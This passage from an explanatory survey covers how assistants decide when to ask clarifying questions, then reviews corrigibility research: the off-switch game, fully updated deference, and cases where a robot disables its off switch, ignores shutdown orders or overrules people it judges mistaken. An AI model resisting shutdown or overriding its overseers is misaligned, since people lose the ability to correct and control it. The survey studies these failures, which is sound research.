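VoI(q) is the value of information of question q, y ranges over the possible answers, and b_y is the belief after answer y. The helper should ask the question with the highest VoI minus cost, if that difference is positive. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to statistics and decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s, and applies it to deciding when an agent should ask during a long task.

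On average, an answer can't make a helper worse off, because the helper can always do what it was going to do anyway. This holds if the helper correctly predicts how likely each answer is and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, includes a proof of this well-known result. A helper that trusts unreliable answers too much can end up worse off by asking.

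There is some evidence that people decide this way too. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses *expected regret*, the amount someone should expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the parfait guess, it is 0.47 × 2, or 0.94, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

In one experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one type of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When the bar had four drinks, uncertainty about the customer's taste made people more likely to list all four. When it had eight, uncertainty made them more likely to ask. A model based on expected regret was better at predicting how often people asked than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort of a long answer.

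The second experiment, with 118 people, gives weaker support. In one scenario a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In others a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated how likely they were to ask. A second possibility raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but a third made no difference. Higher stakes added only four or five points. The theory predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious, yet the second possibility added 21 points with high stakes and 19 with low. This may be because asking a friend takes almost no effort, in which case the calculation also favours asking at the first sign of doubt.

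### Waiting to see what happens next

A helper that waits can learn from what the cook does next, which we ignored when we counted waiting as zero. Suppose the cook is about to reach for a saucepan, a glass or a blender. With the same costs and β as in the original example, the cook reaches for the one their breakfast needs 79 percent of the time. A helper that watches this before acting will be right equally often, which is worth about 0.57. That is nearly as good as asking a cook who gives the wrong answer one time in five, and the cook doesn't have to say anything.

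But the person does some of the work while the helper waits. If correct help is then worth half as much and a mistake is just as bad, waiting is worth about 0.23. (In that case, the helper should do nothing if it sees the saucepan, because the evidence for oatmeal is too weak to act on.) So watching is a good substitute for asking when the person's next action will reveal a lot and most of the work remains.

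In a 2006 version of their work on assistance, Fern and colleagues argued that an assistant will often learn the goal quickly even if it does nothing, and therefore has little reason to act just to get information. Their assistant calculates how much effort each possible action would save under each goal, averages these figures weighted by the probability it assigns to each goal, and picks the action with the highest average. When the goals are hard to tell apart, the best action is often to do nothing for a moment.

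They tested it with 12 people in two simple computer games. In one, players cooked one of seven dishes from six ingredients on two shelves. Most of the recipes shared ingredients, and players had to put back any wrong ingredient the assistant fetched, so the assistant tended to wait instead of fetching the most likely one. Players still needed only about 60 percent as many actions as the most efficient player working alone would have. In the other game, the assistant opened doors for someone crossing a grid, and the player didn't have to undo its mistakes. Players of that game needed less than 50 percent as many actions.

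Real players working alone would have wasted some moves, so these results probably understate the savings. But the researchers assigned the goals because people in earlier trials had changed theirs midway, and a cook's goal is harder to infer when it changes. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, so the study can't show whether asking would have worked better than waiting.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

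Many assistants, including BALI, choose questions by *information gain*, the expected drop in entropy. This measure doesn't account for what the assistant would do with the answer.

Asking whether the cook wants a parfait for its protein or its taste could remove a full bit of uncertainty, but the question's value of information is zero because the helper would do the same thing either way.

Now suppose the helper could add granola with nuts, and there is a 5 percent chance that the cook is allergic. The entropy is only 0.29 bits. If the granola is worth +1 to a cook without the allergy and −50 to a cook with it, the helper should leave it out unless it can ask. Asking lets it add the granola safely 95 percent of the time, so the answer is worth 0.95. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain would ask about the protein first.

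Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information. The two are equal if the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. Information gain is therefore the right measure when the assistant is only needed to form an accurate belief about the goal.

Stopping at a fixed confidence level has a similar fault. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two versions of Twenty Questions. In one, a language model has to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earns 1 point. In the other, it has to identify one of 15 diseases from a patient's conversation with a doctor, and a correct guess earns 10 points. If asking a question takes 0.05 points off the score and would reveal the answer, it is worth asking until the model is 95 percent sure of the animal or 99.5 percent sure of the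 disease. A rule of stopping at 90 percent would stop too soon in both games, and a wrong guess would forfeit ten times as many points in the disease game.

Their method uses a language model to assign a probability to each possibility, simulate answers to some yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and re-estimate the probabilities after each answer. It then applies the VoI formula. The table compares its combined score on the two games with that of the best alternative at each question cost, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

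| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative | Score of best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | Never ask | 0 |

The best alternative keeps changing, which supports the argument against a fixed level. The comparison is also demanding, because Dong and colleagues picked each alternative after trying a range of settings, which an assistant in use can't do. Still, the method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs. At 0.20 it would have done better by never asking. That shouldn't happen on average if its estimates are right, so it must have overestimated how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were less accurate for diseases than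 for animals, which may be part of the reason.

Calculating the value of one question at a time can also undervalue a question whose answer only becomes useful together with later ones. Suppose all 100 animals are equally likely. A yes-or-no question that rules out half of them raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 percent, which is worth 0.01 points. If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent that strictly followed this calculation would skip the first question and guess at random. Yet seven such questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35, leaving a net gain of 0.65. Information gain does better here because it counts each halving of the possibilities as a full bit of progress, and it can be a sensible guide in similar cases.

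### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply value of information to conversations where the possible goals can't be listed. Their system, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), uses a language model for each part of the calculation.

The question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" is ambiguous because there are several versions of the film. REVOIR first has the model write five guesses at what the user means, such as "the 1947 original" or "the 1994 remake". The model then scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the belief, which is a probability for each guess.

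The model then drafts an answer and rates how good it would be if each guess were correct. The value of answering now, V_act, is the weighted average of these ratings minus any penalty for answering. An answer that named only the star of the 1947 film would rate highly under the first guess and poorly under the second.

To find the value of asking, V_ask, the model proposes five questions. For each question, it writes the reply the user would give under each of the five guesses. REVOIR updates its belief after each imagined reply, drafts a new answer and rates it. V_ask is the average rating for the best question, minus a penalty for having to read the question and write the reply. If V_ask is higher than V_act, REVOIR asks that question. Otherwise, it answers.

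The penalty for a message depends on its length. In the main tests, the assistant could write up to 100 words per message and the user up to 50 without penalty. Beyond that the penalty rises, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. A short question therefore carries no penalty even if it interrupts the user at a bad moment, so these tests can't show how REVOIR would weigh a real interruption.

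**Ambiguous questions.** The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with several valid readings each. A language model played the user and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version the assistant's first answer ended the conversation. In the other the simulated user could correct it. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model:

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
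|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Information gain minus cost | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

The range of scores is narrow, since even the correct answer, reworded by a model, scored only 0.62. REVOIR's advantage with this model is mostly that it asked fewer questions. A model that decided for itself whether to ask gave equally good answers but asked two to four times as many questions. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers were also better.

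When GPT-5.4-mini could decide for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above low, and its answers didn't steadily improve as effort increased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether the question was clear.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film instead of asking a question, and with answers like this it beat every method that asked questions. The scoring favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, but listing the possible answers is often reasonable. People in the bar experiment did the same when there were only four drinks to list. This works for information, because the user can skip what they don't need, but a helper making breakfast can't prepare every meal the cook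 might want.

The second test, ADAPT, is a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects. The assistant gets a task such as making an omelet, and the simulated user has preferences they haven't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. An assistant trained on when to ask satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

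REVOIR needed no training, but for these figures it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them it satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. With the examples it beat that assistant by about 6 points, so some of its success must come from asking better questions or making better use of the answers. The test barely penalized questions, so REVOIR apparently asked few because it estimated that most further questions wouldn't change the meal.

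All the users in both tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive simulated user that brushed off one question in five with a reply like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers when its first answer was final. They haven't yet tested it in live conversations with people, who may get annoyed or answer a different question than the one asked.

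### When a correction is cheaper than a question

An assistant that acts on a wrong guess may be corrected, and it can learn about the goal from the correction just as it would from an answer. Suppose the helper fetches a glass for a parfait. If that's wrong, the cook says "No, the blender," and the helper fetches the blender instead. If the correction and the wasted trip together lower the value of the outcome by 0.2, acting is worth 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.8, or about 0.91. If asking lowers the value by 0.1 and gets a reliable answer, it is worth 0.90. Asking therefore gains nothing, and when the helper acts, the cook doesn't have to say anything 53 percent of the time.

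If the helper is about to pour hot milk instead, a correction would come too late, so it should still ask first.

When corrections are possible, REVOIR adds to V_act the chance of a correction multiplied by the value of a second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its best guess, so a guess with a 53 percent probability has a 47 percent chance of being corrected.

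In the question-answering test, allowing corrections cut REVOIR's questions from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation. But total interruptions, counting both questions and corrections, rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. With a more generous word limit, the total fell from 5.6 to 3.9. Most of the other methods asked more questions when the user could correct them, the opposite of what the calculation recommends. The method that asks until entropy is low went from about four questions to ten, because its rule doesn't account for possible corrections.

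All this assumes that the person notices the mistake. The simulated user had the exact intended meaning to check every answer against. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read some of the conversations, take the user's place, and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the intended meaning.

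That is a small sample, but it points to a weakness in relying on corrections. A cook will notice hot milk in a parfait, but someone who asks about the 1994 film and gets the name of the 1947 actor may not notice the mistake, and the assistant will take their silence as approval. REVOIR's calculation therefore undervalues asking first when a mistake would be hard to notice.

### Asking the person or checking the world

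Sometimes the helper knows the goal but still doesn't know what to do. If the cook wants a parfait and the glasses aren't in their usual cupboard, the helper could ask where they are or look in the dishwasher. An agent working with databases and websites is usually in this position. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. When information was missing, the agent could have found it by checking records or rules in 89.1 percent of cases, and needed it from the user in the other 10.9 percent.

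Their system, PROUR, tries to tell the two apart before it asks anything. A language model proposes several readings of the user's goal. For each reading k, it estimates a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next action. With p̄ as the average of these distributions and H as entropy,

uncertainty about the user = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)

uncertainty about the world = average of H(p_k)

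Suppose the user is equally likely to want a parfait or a smoothie, and the helper would certainly fetch a glass for the parfait and the blender for the smoothie. The distribution over the helper's next action has 1 bit of entropy when averaged over both goals and none when either goal is known, so all the uncertainty is about the user and the helper should ask. If the helper is sure the user wants a parfait but thinks the glass is equally likely to be in the dishwasher or on the table, every reading of what the user wants leaves the same 1 bit of uncertainty, and the helper should look. PROUR measures uncertainty over next actions instead of goals, so two readings that lead to the same action don't trigger a question.

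When both kinds of uncertainty are high, PROUR asks the user first, because the facts worth checking may depend on the goal. Checking first is sometimes better. For example, if a passenger wants a "later" flight and only one later flight has seats, checking first makes the question unnecessary.

On τ-bench, PROUR completed 28.2 percent of tasks on average, compared with 23.6 percent for the best earlier method and 17.4 percent for the same agent without help. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2 percent, and one that could only check facts reached 22.9 percent. Simply telling a language model to choose between asking, checking and acting gave 25.8 percent, so the uncertainty calculation adds a little. The version that could only check facts beat PROUR on airline tasks by less than one task out of 50, but on retail tasks it did worse than the agent without help.

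These low success rates come from a small model, Qwen3-8B. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised success from 37.1 to 48.2 percent. Most of that gain didn't depend on Li and colleagues' specially trained question writer, since success still reached 46.9 percent with an ordinary model in its place.

PROUR shares some problems with earlier methods. If all the proposed interpretations rest on the same wrong assumption, they match and the agent doesn't ask. PROUR also compares each kind of uncertainty with a fixed threshold, so the agent is no more likely to ask before cancelling a booking than before looking one up.

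A simpler approach is to have the model report the two kinds of doubt separately. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a single confidence score can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and that the agent should ask a question only when the request is vague. Matsnev prompts the model for its confidence in the next action and for a separate score from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the request is. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask.

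Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 with separate scores and 0.39 with a single confidence score. On shopping tasks, it was 0.46 with separate scores and 0.18 with a single score.

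Those are large improvements over a poor starting point. But half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. On household tasks, the separate scores led to the right decision about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always asking. On shopping tasks, they did so 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. No single threshold was best for every model, and the models' confidence in their actions was consistently too high.

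Better questions also didn't help agents finish more tasks. Across all the tests, average success fell slightly, from 28.6 percent with the single score to 27.0 percent with separate ones. One model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, dropped from 54 to 23 percent on the household tasks with missing details, even though asking about an incomplete request revealed the full goal. Matsnev found that agents often used so much of their reasoning to judge whether the request was complete that they did little reasoning about the next action.

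## Whether uncertainty about the goal makes an assistant defer

A helper that weighs the value of information asks the cook a question when the answer is likely to improve what it does next. Some researchers hope that similar reasoning will keep much more powerful AI systems under control. They argue that a system unsure of what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because an order to stop is information about what they want. Researchers disagree about whether that reason lasts as the system learns more.

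### The assistance game

The argument starts from the assistance game, the setup in which Laidlaw and colleagues trained their house-building assistant. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the robot. Both then receive the same reward:

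R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for whatever the reward depends on, such as which breakfast the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values.

The robot's goal is for the person to get the right breakfast, so it benefits from finding out which one that is. Nobody has to program it specifically to watch or ask, because either can help it serve the person better later.

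The person also has a reason to teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible in front of a robot is a poor teacher. They would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Teaching can be worthwhile even if it makes the person's own work worse. In another of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples. A robot that saw this would infer that they prefer staples and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that infers they value the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

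Laidlaw and colleagues credit Fern and colleagues as well with introducing assistance games, under the name "hidden-goal MDPs". In that earlier model, the person is part of the environment and acts in a fixed pattern, so they never adapt their behaviour to teach the assistant.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that finding the best help in this model is PSPACE-complete, a level of difficulty for which no fast general method is known, even when wrong help does no harm. In the harmless case, though, an assistant that offers the help most likely to be accepted does nearly as well. Each time the person turns down an offer, the total prior probability of the goals that remain possible falls by at least half. If the true goal had a prior of one eighth, the assistant can make at most three mistakes. Averaging this maximum over all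 the goals gives the entropy limit from the first section.

The proof also covers an assistant with the wrong prior. If the cook always wants oatmeal but the helper gave it a prior of 1 percent, the helper can make up to six mistakes. If the prior was zero, there is no limit.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot that a person may want to turn off. The robot can carry out an action, turn itself off, or announce the action and let the person either allow it or press the switch. The action's value to the person is U, and turning off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U but has a belief about it.

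If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Letting them decide is then worth at least as much as anything the robot could do alone:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's belief. Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and turning itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. The person's decision is free information, which, as shown earlier, can't make a helper worse off on average.

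This works only if the switch carries information. If the robot thinks the person presses it at random, with probability one half, letting them decide is worth only half of 0.2, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 0.6 − e in this example, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

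| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of letting a perfect judge decide | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure should therefore overrule someone who is wrong 2 percent of the time. Sometimes that is the right result. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

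They also work out the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, when its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

π′(U) is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot should defer when Δ is positive. More uncertainty therefore favours deferring, provided the person's choices follow what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and noisy rationality unrealistic, and solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error.

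One reply to the worry about human error is that, under noisy rationality, people are more reliable when more is at stake. With β = 1, someone wrongly judges an action worth +1 or −1 about 27 percent of the time, but an action worth +10 or −10 only about once in 22,000. This assumes the person can see what is at stake, and someone approving a long list of commands from an AI agent may not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot's help is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than that defers more but is less useful, and this loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by making the robot less sure of itself.

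### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. With another source of information, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection. In the example above, suppose the person is wrong one time in ten, so letting them decide is worth 0.5. The robot can get 0.6 if it can keep watching until it knows U and then act only if the action is good. Once it knows U, it has nothing to gain from deferring. If it can predict that it will learn U later, it has a reason not to let anyone turn it off now.

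This is harmless if the robot ends up with the right answer, since a helper that knows you want oatmeal has no need to keep asking. The danger is that it may take in all the evidence it can get and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is uncertain about the colour, it has a reason to listen to people, but nothing they say about colour will change its goal of making paperclips. If they try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour and keeps making paperclips.

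The Arbital article considers several repairs. One is an AI that believes watching people won't reveal the true goal. This conflicts with its reason for deferring, which is that it expects people to pursue the true goal well, so their behaviour should reveal something about it. Another is an AI whose uncertainty can't be resolved, but it would pursue the average of the remaining possibilities as if that were a fixed goal. The last is an AI that expects its own reasoning to reach the wrong answer whatever evidence it uses, except when it concludes that it should shut down, but nobody had worked out how to build one.

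Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, replied to the objection in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. Otherwise, he said, it would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. If it preferred to keep watching, that would be a problem only if watching might do harm, and then it should ask about that too. He added that if its final goal were only 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the benefit.

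Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the objection, answered that an AI stops learning well before it is certain, when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, and that its best guess at that point could still be disastrous. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want and nobody could correct it.

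Russell is right that uncertainty helps while the true goal is still among the possibilities. The 99.9 percent figure is less reassuring, because it assumes that people lose little from the AI's error. Skalse and Abate showed that a small mistake about how a person makes decisions can produce a large mistake about what they want.

### Confident and mistaken

The helper whose list of possible goals did not include a packed lunch became 96 percent sure that the cook's goal was a parfait. In the off-switch game, a helper that sure would have little reason to let the cook decide.

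Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds games to show how a programming error can make a robot ignore a person's orders. In one game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. That value is always at least 2, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Across all robots, the error leads to a loss of 50 in 5 percent of games, or 2.5 per game on average, and no instructions from the person can make up for that loss.

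Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. That plan is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can.

Carey then tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward gives even a working robot a reason to shut itself down, so it does no useful work. Setting the reward equal to what the robot expects to gain by continuing is effective only if avoiding the command carries some penalty. If avoiding it brings even a small benefit, the robot avoids it.

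The earlier theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are right, so they don't rule out these games. The one-in-ten error rate is invented, so the games show that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is. Still, Carey makes a good point that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. It's safer for the switch to depend on a small piece of code that people can check than on everything the robot believes about what they want.

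*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related model in which a person gives orders and a robot chooses whether to follow them. If the robot models the person correctly, trying to infer what they want works at least as well on average as always obeying, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns what the person wants, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

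The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a helper whose model includes taste and speed but not allergies can't explain why someone who likes granola would say "no granola", so it may treat the order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and they sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

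They also propose a way for a robot to notice that it is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot with the right features nearly always would have, so if it often would not have, it should keep obeying. The check uses the kind of warning that the kitchen helper discarded when the cook screwed the lid onto the jar. In simulations, it helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Carey objects that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has other kinds.

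**Actions that can't correct the robot.** A robot can be impossible to correct even when its list of possible goals includes the right one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

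Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 75 percent sure of B. It assumes the person acts as if working alone, so it expects someone who wants B to put the next block at the side half the time. A block at the side therefore favours A by only two to one. The robot is still 60 percent sure of B, and it completes B by putting a block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot completes B by adding one at the side. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

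The person can correct the robot if it assumes that they choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in a class of games like this one, the person can reveal any of the possible goals in a single move, whatever the robot believed at first. Such a robot relies on intended recognition, described in the first section. Assuming that the person is trying to inform it removes one cause of persistent mistakes, but doesn't help if the person's goal is missing from the robot's list.

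### "Do what I mean, and check"

Designers could instead have the assistant aim to follow instructions and check that it has understood them. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks assistants by how much of the person's meaning they understand. At the bottom, the assistant understands nothing beyond the task, so someone has to inspect every plan. If asked to cure a cancer, it might propose a plan that kills the patient. At successively higher levels, it avoids side effects that people usually dislike, points out where it expects a different result than the person does, and uses a psychological model of the person to work out what they meant. Above that, it notices when the person would change their mind if they knew more. At the top, it does what they would have asked for if they were as intelligent as it is.

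In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) argues for using this approach with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about any subject. Herd compares such an AI to a good employee who, when asked for a report, first says which report they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. Even if they are sure that their boss deep down wants a holiday, they don't clear the boss's calendar without asking.

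Such an assistant learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what is good for them. Herd estimates that language models already interpret people correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The designers don't have to settle what people ultimately value before turning the assistant on, and the person can change course as they learn more.

Herd's assistant differs in practice from one that infers values when an instruction conflicts with everything else the assistant knows. Suppose a cook who is trying to eat less sugar asks for chocolate sauce on a parfait. An assistant that infers values treats the request as more evidence about what the cook values, and could decide that the cook would be better off without the sauce. Herd's assistant might mention the sugar, but it would add the sauce if the cook still wanted it. It would defer just as much if it became more certain of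 what is best for the cook.

Herd lists several difficulties with the proposal in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). An assistant that aims to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from replacing that instruction. If designers instead made it care most about following the next instruction, it would have a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't follow instructions while switched off. Herd suggests ranking the assistant's goals, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third, but admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.

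A commenter on that post objected that the proposal brings back the problem it was meant to avoid, because an assistant would have to know what someone values to know perfectly what they mean. Herd agreed that perfect understanding would require this, but replied that following instructions tolerates mistakes better, because the person can explain further and the assistant can ask. That seems right for ordinary requests, where people usually notice a misunderstanding before it does much damage.

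Another commenter pointed out that people's wishes can conflict. Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may really want to quit or really want to smoke, and the instruction "help me do what I want" doesn't specify which. A third commenter argued that an assistant can't handle instructions that harm other people with a list of forbidden actions and has to weigh the consequences, which requires it to understand human values. Herd agreed that developers might combine the two approaches, but expected them to keep instruction-following dominant so that people could still correct the system.

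Herd's assistant should check with the person before it does anything consequential, but it has to recognise which actions those are. If it doesn't know about the cook's nut allergy, adding granola will look like a minor step. The person can also stop paying attention. Arbital warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the assistant is right so often that people approve its plans without reading them. If it proposes twenty plans a day and 99 percent of them are right, a person who approves them all will approve a bad one about every five days.

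## Choosing and wording the question

Once a question is worth asking, the helper can confirm its best guess, offer a choice between options, ask an open question, or present a finished proposal for the cook to accept or reject. The table shows how a cook packing a lunch might reply to each if the helper's list contains only three breakfasts.

| Form | What the helper says | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
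| Confirmation | "Are you making a parfait?" | "No." |
| Choice | "Oatmeal, a parfait or a smoothie?" | "Um, a parfait, I suppose." |
| Open question | "What are you making?" | "My lunch." |
| Proposal | "Here's your parfait." | "I can't carry that on the bus." |

A confirmation takes one word or a nod to answer, but a "no" doesn't tell the helper what the cook wants instead. A choice is nearly as easy to answer, and it can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. But the options come from the helper's own list. A cook who is putting yogurt into a jar may say "parfait" because it is the closest option, and a helper that was already 96 percent sure of that then has an answer that seems to support its guess. Adding "something else" to the list helps, but anyone who picks it then has to explain, so a busy cook may still choose the closest option.

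An open question can reveal a goal the helper never considered. But the cook has to do more of the work, and may just say "something quick" or may not know what to say. The simulated writers in *DiscoverLLM*, for example, couldn't describe the tone they wanted.

A finished proposal suits people who recognise what they want only when they see it. But it takes longer to check, and a bare rejection reveals very little. If a parfait involves five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add nuts, there are 32 versions, and "not that one" rules out only one of them. It is also hard to tell from a proposal what it leaves out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) discusses an image tool whose users pick the pictures they prefer while the software adjusts the prompt. The tool relies on the original prompt to name the essential elements,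 because a search through pictures is unlikely to turn up a missing one.

An assistant can also mix types of question. Pranav and colleagues mention a design tool that switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions as the user answers or rejects them, because each type takes a different amount of effort.

### Splitting the possibilities

Suppose the cook is equally likely to want oatmeal, pancakes, a parfait or a smoothie, and the helper can ask only yes-or-no questions. "Do you want something warm?" leaves two breakfasts whatever the answer is. "Do you want a parfait?" leaves one breakfast if the answer is yes, but three times out of four the answer is no and three remain. The helper's belief starts with 2 bits of entropy. Asking about warmth removes 1 bit, and asking about the parfait removes 0.81 bits on average.

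With so few goals, the difference between the two methods hardly matters. Splitting always finds the right breakfast in two questions, while asking about the breakfasts one by one takes 2.25 on average. With 16 equally likely goals, splitting takes four questions, while asking one by one takes 8.4 on average.

Asking the person to confirm a goal works better when one goal is much more likely than the others. If the cook wants a parfait with probability 0.7 and each of the other three dishes with probability 0.1, "Do you want a parfait?" removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty on average, while "Do you want something warm?" removes 0.72. If the other three are equally likely, the confirmation removes more uncertainty whenever the parfait's probability is above 40 percent.

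A confirmation can be better even when all four breakfasts are equally likely, if the helper has time for only one question. Say the right help is worth +1, the wrong help −1 and doing nothing 0. After the question about warmth, the helper still has an even chance of choosing wrongly, so acting is worth 0 on average. If it asks about the parfait instead, one time in four it learns what to do, and otherwise it can do nothing. That makes the confirmation worth 0.25 and the split worth 0, before subtracting any penalty for interrupting. With time for two questions, the split is better, at 1 versus 0.5. A helper that chooses questions by information gain would choose the split in both cases.

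### "This one?"

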